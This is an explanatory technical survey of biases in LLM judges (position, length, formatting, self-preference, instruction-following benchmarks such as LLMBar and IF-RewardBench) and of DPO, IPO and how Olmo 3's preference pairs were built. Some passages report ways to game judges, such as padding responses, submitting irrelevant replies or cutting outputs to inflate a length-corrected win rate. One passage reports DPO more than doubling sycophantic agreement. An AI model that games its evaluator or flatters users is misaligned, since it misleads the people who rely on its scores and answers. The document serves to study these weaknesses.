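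Rankings can correlate highly even when the judge is wrong about some pairs of responses. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on individual pairs by having 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on MT-Bench responses. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63% for the first question in each conversation. Agreement between GPT-4 and the voters rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to almost 100% for very unequal ones.

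In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on the same benchmark and argue that such percentages are misleading. The best judge agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Some of this gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and the kappa seems to include. With two equally common answers and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

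A judge's performance on one benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people voted for the response they preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct.

The three benchmarks' original judges and opponents are now far behind the best models. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left little room for improvement, and Norman and colleagues used the benchmark only to test judges. Recent papers often set up their own comparisons with current models as judges. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for their quality ratings. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare responses in both orders and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample again. For instruction-following, researchers also use the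 verifiers and rubrics described earlier. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asking judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and picked whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24% and picked whichever came first in 75%. This is a hard test because two answers from the same model may be equally good.

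Newer judges still often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS 120B, the most consistent judge, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the least consistent.

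Norman and colleagues measured how far a judge's overall choices depart from an even split between first and second place. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. An unreliable judge can also score low on this measure. If half of its reversals favour the first response and half the second, they cancel out in the total, even though the verdicts on those pairs are arbitrary.

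Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one. One reason could be that the summaries were more alike in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality.

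Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the same verdict when Norman and colleagues repeated a test, but its verdicts were 12.5 points from an even split between the two positions. The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. This removes the advantage of either position, but it can't show which response the judge prefers when the verdict changes with the order. A judge whose verdicts often change will therefore push every win rate towards 50%.

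Another approach is to estimate the bias together with the models' scores. *DIAL* (2026) describes how the Bradley–Terry model can include display order. In the simplest version, the probability that the first response wins becomes

$$\text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + b),$$

where $b$ is the advantage of coming first. This works only if the order varies. If one model always comes first, no amount of data can separate its quality from the advantage of its position.

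### Length bias and AlpacaEval's correction

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, was easier to influence with ordinary instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Some of this difference may reflect real quality, because a detailed response can be more useful, but a benchmark whose scores change this much with one line in the prompt is easy to exploit.

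Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference. In simplified notation,

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(q + w \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d_x\right).$$

Here $q$ is the model's advantage over the opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The weight $w$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and $d_x$ adjusts for prompt $x$, since the opponent is better at some tasks than others. The tanh function levels off, so going from 2,000 extra characters to 3,000 matters less than the first 1,000.

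After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero for every prompt and average the predictions. Suppose $q + d_x$ is −0.4, $w$ is 1, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted preference is sigmoid(0.36), or 59%. Setting $\Delta$ to zero removes the length term and lowers the prediction to sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%, so the response would probably have lost at equal length.

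| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction greatly reduced the effect of the instructions for GPT-4 Turbo, but reduced it much less for Claude 2.1. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short responses moved up 20 places.

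The regression can't determine why longer responses win. If a model's longer responses contain more useful information, the correction may remove some of that real advantage. It also assumes that responses should be compared at equal length. A user who asks for one sentence wants one sentence, however long the opponent's response is, and neither the original nor the corrected win rate measures whether a response stays within the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when the requested length changed.

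The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 responses and cut each one to a few characters unless it did well and was about as long as the opponent's. The regression attributed the defeats to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $w$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

Length bias may matter less with newer judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found the bias strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, including small models. But they used only one set of judging instructions, and their measure doesn't hold quality constant. A developer can test a particular judge for length bias by padding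 some responses, as Zheng and colleagues did.

### Formatting

Li and colleagues extended the idea of length control to headings, bold text and lists. They added the differences in these features, along with length, to the Bradley–Terry model. To test this, they gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style and compared its Arena-Hard scores:

| Instruction | Original score | Style-controlled score |
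|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use as much Markdown formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

After the correction, the model could no longer raise its score by adding detail. But the version with the most formatting fell well below the standard one, although their original scores were almost equal. Either its content was worse, or the correction lowered its score too much.

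People also respond to style, and Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking with a similar correction. Arena-Hard's rank correlation with that ranking was 0.986 when both used style control. This suggests that judges and people agree well about which models are better once style is accounted for. But correcting for style isn't always desirable, because formatting is part of the answer when, for example, the prompt asks for a table.

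### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge may favour its own responses or those of related models. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges also favoured other companies' models, so Zheng and colleagues did not consider the effect proven.

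The effect on rankings was small in later tests. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and Anthropic models 0.8 places lower. When they combined its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI models ranked 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and Anthropic models 0.4 places higher. These averages cover only nine models. Dubois and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. A small bias can still matter between close competitors. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 led by more on ComplexIF when it judged its own responses.

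The cause may be familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses evidence that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A judge from another company could then have the same bias if it was trained on similar text.

Using judges from several model families is a reasonable precaution. The problem is smaller when the same model writes both responses, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, which compared different search set-ups with GPT-5.1 writing all the responses. It may be larger when the judge has also labelled the data used to train one of the models.

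### Do judges notice when a response ignores the instruction?

A judge without any of these biases could still reward a pleasant response to the wrong request. Researchers once achieved high win rates on a benchmark of this kind by submitting the same irrelevant reply to every prompt.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one response follows the instruction. In 319 of them, the other response is meant to look better. For some of these pairs, the researchers had a stronger model answer a similar but different instruction. For example, if the prompt asks for three questions a customer might ask about a chipped mug, the misleading response could be a polished reply to a customer. The researchers kept pairs that fooled most of their ChatGPT judges, then checked them by hand.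 Experts agreed on the right answer 94% of the time.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Telling it to prioritize instruction-following raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. Having it also write its own criteria and a reference answer before judging raised that to 82.8%. By 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7% on these pairs and DeepSeek-V3.2 88.1%.

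### IF-RewardBench

Choosing between a response that follows the instruction and an unrelated one is easier than ranking several responses that each break a different constraint. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder task with 842 instructions, which have 5.4 constraints on average. Of these instructions, 393 are single prompts, 202 are conversations and 247 include a system prompt. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. Because all eight come from the same model, their writing style is similar and a judge can't rank them by favouring one model over another.

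Scripts or human annotators checked every response against every constraint. The researchers then built a preference graph for each instruction, which records the pairs in which one response is clearly better. Response A is better than B only if A meets every constraint that B meets and at least one more:

| | Under 100 words | Mentions the mug | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
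| Response B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response C | No | No | Yes |

The graph for this example contains "A is better than B" and "A is better than C". It doesn't rank B against C, even though B meets more constraints, because that would require deciding how much each constraint matters. Annotators also removed ambiguous pairs, such as those where the response that broke more constraints was better written, and kept 71.2%. The final benchmark has 9,145 preferences. The better response is longer in 49% of them, so choosing by length would not help.

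Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges in two ways. In the first, the judge received a list of the constraints, marked each as met or not, and ranked the responses by the share met. In the second, it compared whole responses in pairs without the list, and the researchers converted the results to a ranking. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the judge orders every pair correctly and 0 when it does no better than chance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order.

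| Judge | Detecting constraints that are met (F1) | Detecting violations (F1) | Ranking with the list (tau) | Ranking without the list (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
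| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

Most judges did well in the first column, but that column is not very informative because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.85 there, close to Llama 3.3 70B's score, and zero for detecting violations. The judges differ much more in detecting violations, with scores from 0.335 to 0.681.

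Every judge tested with and without the list of constraints ranked responses better with it. Models trained specifically to score responses did worse than the strong general models, and the best of these specialised models had a tau of 0.133 without the list. Judges were better at checking numbers and formats than style or role-play, and worse when there were many constraints or when stronger models wrote the responses. GLM-4.6's tau with the list fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when the researchers turned off reasoning, and rose to 0.484 when they took the majority of five judgements.

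Some judges did far worse than chance on one group of prompts, in which the system prompt and the user often gave conflicting instructions. The benchmark gives priority to the system prompt. GLM-4.6 had a tau of −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had −0.474, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini were slightly above zero. In one example, the system prompt required three bullet points and some words in capitals, and the user asked for five bullet points and no capitals. Gemini 3 Flash listed the conflicts correctly but gave priority to the user's instructions and chose the response that followed them. A developer who wants the system prompt to take priority should probably say so in the judge's instructions.

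Wen and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is in practice. They collected 300 new instructions, had a model write eight responses to each, and asked 15 judges to pick the best. Human annotators determined what share of the constraints the chosen responses met. The researchers report that IF-RewardBench predicted these results significantly better than earlier benchmarks for judges. Based on their published scores for judging without the list, IF-RewardBench put 96 of the 105 possible pairs of judges in the same order as the practical test, while LLMBar and two other benchmarks did so for 83 to 85.

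The judges differed much less in the quality of the responses they chose than in tau, because a weak judge does little harm when most of the available responses are already fairly good. Without the list, responses chosen by GPT-5 mini met 85.7% of the constraints, and those chosen by Llama 3.1 8B, whose tau was zero, met 79.6%.

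## How does DPO turn judgements of responses into training?

DPO takes pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and trains the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. In theory it leads to the same model as RLHF, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Some developers label the pairs by assuming that a stronger model's response is better than a weaker model's, instead of using people or an LLM judge. In tests for Olmo 3, pairs made this way raised the average benchmark score but lowered the score on IFEval.

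### The method DPO simplifies

Once RLHF developers have a reward model $r$, they train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The reward model learned from responses like the reference model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. Generating text involves discrete choices of tokens, which rules out ordinary gradient methods, so developers use reinforcement learning. This means running several models and generating new responses throughout training.

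### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and removed the reward model in four steps.

1. **Find the best model for a given reward.** For any prompt $x$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

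and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible responses 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best model gives them 73% and 27% if $\beta$ is 1, and 88% and 12% if $\beta$ is 0.5.

2. **Solve for the reward.** Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

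$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

3. **Put this into the Bradley–Terry model.** Only the difference between two rewards matters there. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels.

4. **Train the model on the observed choices.** Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and making the choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

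$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l)\right], \qquad \hat{r}_i = \beta \left(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The score $\hat{r}_i$ is a response's implicit reward, and the margin is $\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals an implicit reward plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

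DPO's match with RLHF applies to their ideal solutions, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences and that training finds the optimum. With limited data, the two methods can produce quite different models.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probabilities of two responses as follows:

| | Reference model | Model in training | Change | Implicit reward |
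|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −42 | −40 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected response | −50 | −53 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log sigmoid(0.5), or 0.474. Before training, the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes, so it would be the same if both had become less probable but the rejected response's log-probability had fallen by 5 more.

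The gradient for this pair determines what the next training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w) \cdot \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The sigmoid is the pair's weight, which here is sigmoid(−0.5), or 0.378. It depends on how well the implicit rewards already order the pair:

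| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

DPO gives a large weight to a pair of responses that the model ranks in the wrong order, while a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affects training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

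The only judgement DPO receives is which response was preferred, so it can't distinguish an excellent response that beat a good one from a bad response that beat a worse one. Neither of the two shop replies in the rubric example met every criterion, but if a judge had to choose between them, DPO would still train the model to favour the winner.

### People, LLM judges and verifiers

Rafailov and colleagues mostly used existing datasets in which people had chosen between two responses, including the Reddit summaries described earlier. In a smaller test with film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs instead.

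Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4 to label responses. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. They gave GPT-4 the four responses together, and it scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. This produced 340,025 pairs of responses, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled dataset in their comparison.

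Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores to train a reward model. An average can favour a response that ignores part of the instruction. A response that scores 2 for instruction-following and 5 on the other three averages 4.25, which beats a response that scores 4 throughout. The labels also match people's choices only partly. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the response people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Some of the remaining mismatch is probably because people disagree with each other.

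Verifiers can label pairs too, but one that checks for repeated words would choose "Tiramisu: delicious!" over an ordinary recipe.

DPO also passes the judge's biases on to the model. If the judge prefers long responses, the chosen ones will tend to be longer and the model will learn to write more. An evaluation with the same judge would then probably score the model higher for the extra length.

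### Pairs written by the model itself

In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both responses, so the pairs cover what it is likely to write, including its usual mistakes. Public datasets mostly contain other models' responses, some of which the reference model would almost never produce. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for a dataset, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses so that the reference model would give them reasonably high probability.

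Even the model's own responses become outdated as training changes it, so online methods create new pairs during training. For example, Qwen2's developers sampled several responses from the current model and had a reward model select the best and worst, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction between offline and online learning to classify DPO methods.

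Generating responses during training and labelling them with an automatic judge brings back much of the work that DPO avoids. It also gives the model more chances to produce responses that the judge overrates, which the next round of training would reinforce.

### How Olmo 3's developers built their pairs

The Allen Institute for AI published its preference data for Olmo 3, a family of open models, in late 2025. The Instruct models were trained on about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides these into 125,000 strong–weak pairs, 125,000 labelled by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations.

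In a strong–weak pair, Qwen3 32B writes the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, writes the rejected one. The labels depend only on which model wrote each response, so nobody compares the two. The method relies on the "delta learning" hypothesis that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

The GPT-labelled pairs were disappointing at first. As *Olmo 3* (2025) explains, switching to a newer judge and newer models gave no better results than the older OLMo 2 data. The developers suspected that most of the responses were now good, which left little contrast. They therefore made sure that every set included responses from weak models, and then used the worst response in each set as the rejected one. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter development model:

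| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-labelled, newer models | 55.4 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Strong–weak pairs only | 57.6 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
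| Strong–weak and GPT-labelled pairs | 60.4 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The combination had the best average score, but about 70% of its lead over strong–weak pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. None of the new datasets raised the SFT model's IFEval score, and strong–weak pairs alone lowered it by 4.6 points while nearly doubling the model's AlpacaEval score.

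One possible reason is that the strong–weak label is often unrelated to the constraints. In their thinking modes, the two Qwen models scored 87.4 and 62.3 on IFEval. If these are percentages of prompts passed, and the models' failures are independent, the stronger model alone passes 33% of prompts and the weaker model alone passes 8%. On the other 59%, both pass or both fail. This estimate is rough because the Instruct pairs came from the same models with thinking turned off.

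### Does the contrast matter more than the chosen response?

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 provides the clearest evidence that the contrast between responses matters. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, raised it to 72.9. The model could apparently learn from the difference between two responses even when imitating the better one made it worse. IFEval was again an exception, as its score fell from 79.7 to 75.2 after DPO.

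*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and that more contrast helps largely because it improves the chosen responses. Olmo 3's results don't settle this, but the rejected responses seem to have mattered at least a little. In one step in the table, the developers changed only how they picked the rejected response, and the average rose by 1.1 points.

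The contrast between paired responses can also train a model towards unwanted traits, such as excessive length. Large models tend to write longer responses, so Olmo 3's developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens for chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered some benchmark scores, particularly in mathematics, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter responses when they tried the models themselves. The model trained with this limit also did better after reinforcement learning.

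Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that length is only one of many such cues. Suppose the strong model uses bold text in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the weak model in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only whether each response has bold text, and guesses when there is no difference, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

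$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|.$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the figure is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. For one pair of models answering mathematics questions, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

Curci and colleagues then compared pairs from two fixed models with pairs from many models ranked by an LLM judge, using the same prompts. Training on the judged pairs raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points and its IFEval score by 7.8. With the fixed-model pairs, the changes averaged −0.1 and −0.3. Models trained on the fixed-model pairs got better at telling chosen from rejected responses, but their benchmark scores mostly didn't improve.

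When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, the average improved for three of the four models they retested. Qwen1.5-4B's change on IFEval went from about zero to +9.1 points. This fits the explanation that models were learning superficial cues, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't remove those cues and retrain.

Strong–weak pairs look worse in their results than in Olmo 3's, where such pairs alone matched the best GPT-labelled set on average. The two projects used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the difference. In both, judged pairs from many models worked better than strong–weak pairs on IFEval.

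Strong–weak pairs may also increase sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training on strong–weak pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on GPT-labelled pairs alone.

### When one response always wins

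The DPO loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, so every pair keeps pushing the margin between its two responses wider. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

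A small sample of people will often agree on which response is better even though people in general rarely do. If 80% of people prefer a response, three people chosen at random will all pick it 51% of the time. If each pair has only one label, every preference looks unanimous.

RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice, developers regularise the reward model so it never learns infinite rewards, which keeps the language model closer to the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

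Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), first appeared in 2023. It maximises the probability that people prefer the model's responses to those of a fixed model, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. A probability can't exceed 1, so there is a limit to what the model can gain by moving away from the reference. Let $h$ be the margin before multiplying by $\beta$:

$$h = \frac{\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l}{\beta}.$$

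The loss for one pair, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

In the worked pair, $h$ is 2 + 3 = 5. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the target is also 5, so the IPO loss is zero and the pair produces no update. DPO would keep increasing $h$. If $h$ reached 30, IPO would reduce it toward 5, while DPO would still increase it slightly.

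The losses also treat disagreement differently. The table shows the value of $h$ that each would aim for if many people labelled the same pair, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1 and no other pairs to consider:

| Share who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

Going from 80% to 95% raises DPO's target by more than going from 50% to 80%. IPO's target rises in proportion to the share.

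IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this target may be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking of the two responses. If the rejected response starts 8 ahead in log-probability, narrowing the gap by 5 still leaves it 3 ahead.

The original evidence for IPO was also limited. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared it with DPO on simple bandit problems, which involve choosing among a few fixed options, and not on language models. Their experiments support the theory but provide little evidence about which method produces better responses to real prompts.

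Another remedy is to stop training early, as Olmo 3's developers did. When they varied the number of strong–weak pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. They therefore tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate and accepted a compromise between tasks.

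### Ties and wrong labels

DPO has no label for two equally good responses, and developers often discard such pairs. Llama 3's developers kept only pairs in which the chosen response was clearly better. Chen and colleagues tested keeping the close pairs. They had a translation model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best version with the worst to make a clear preference, and paired the two with the closest scores to make a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse but kept the trained model closer to the reference model.

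They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with versions that allow ties. In one of these, by Rao and Kupper, the probabilities for a pair with margin $d$ are

$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \text{sigmoid}(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{rejected wins}) = \text{sigmoid}(-d - \alpha),$$

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to log 3, so that two equal responses tie half the time. At a margin of 0.5, the chosen response wins 35% of the time, the rejected one wins 17%, and they tie 48%. When the label is a tie, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so training pulls the two implicit rewards together. With this loss, adding near-ties no longer reduced the quality of translations or summaries.

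Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they look the same as correct ones. They can also have more influence on training. If the model has learned to favour the better response but the label marks the worse one as preferred, the margin is negative and the example gets a large weight.

A simple correction, usually called conservative DPO, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. With $m$ as the margin, the loss becomes

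$$-(1 - \varepsilon) \log \text{sigmoid}(m) - \varepsilon \log \text{sigmoid}(-m).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the margin towards infinity. The weight of the pair in the worked example falls from 0.378 to 0.278.

This works best for random mistakes, which partly cancel out over many pairs. It doesn't correct for a judge that consistently prefers long responses, because those labels all push the model toward longer responses.

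Some judgements that look like mistakes are differences in taste. Liu and colleagues note that standard DPO assumes everyone has the same preferences, so it tends to favour the majority. One alternative they describe, MinMax-DPO, aims to train a model that does as well as possible for the group of annotators it serves worst.

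## How was DPO evaluated, and has the verdict held?

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on three tasks and was much simpler to run. In two larger comparisons in 2024, reinforcement learning did better, usually by a small margin. By 2026, which method did better depended on the model and the test, and DPO was still part of some published training recipes. Some of the win rates behind these results may also reflect longer responses, or a judge that had labelled the training data.

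Most of these comparisons are between DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF at the time. PPO makes responses with high reward-model scores more likely while limiting the size of each update.

### The experiments of 2023

In the first test, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, so they could measure reward and KL divergence directly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier labelled the six resulting pairs per opening. They did 22 training runs with several methods, varying $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target divergence for PPO.

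DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's. The two methods have the same ideal solution, so this gap means PPO failed to get close to it. The result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but positive sentiment is a very simple preference.

The second test used the Reddit summaries described earlier. The researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on people's choices, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written references. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a temperature of zero. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO could fall to the level of untuned GPT-J, while DPO's win rate fell much less. The researchers had hardly tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done better still.

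They then tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 26%. DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text, but both models usually lost to the references, even though these came from the news dataset discussed earlier for its poor summaries.

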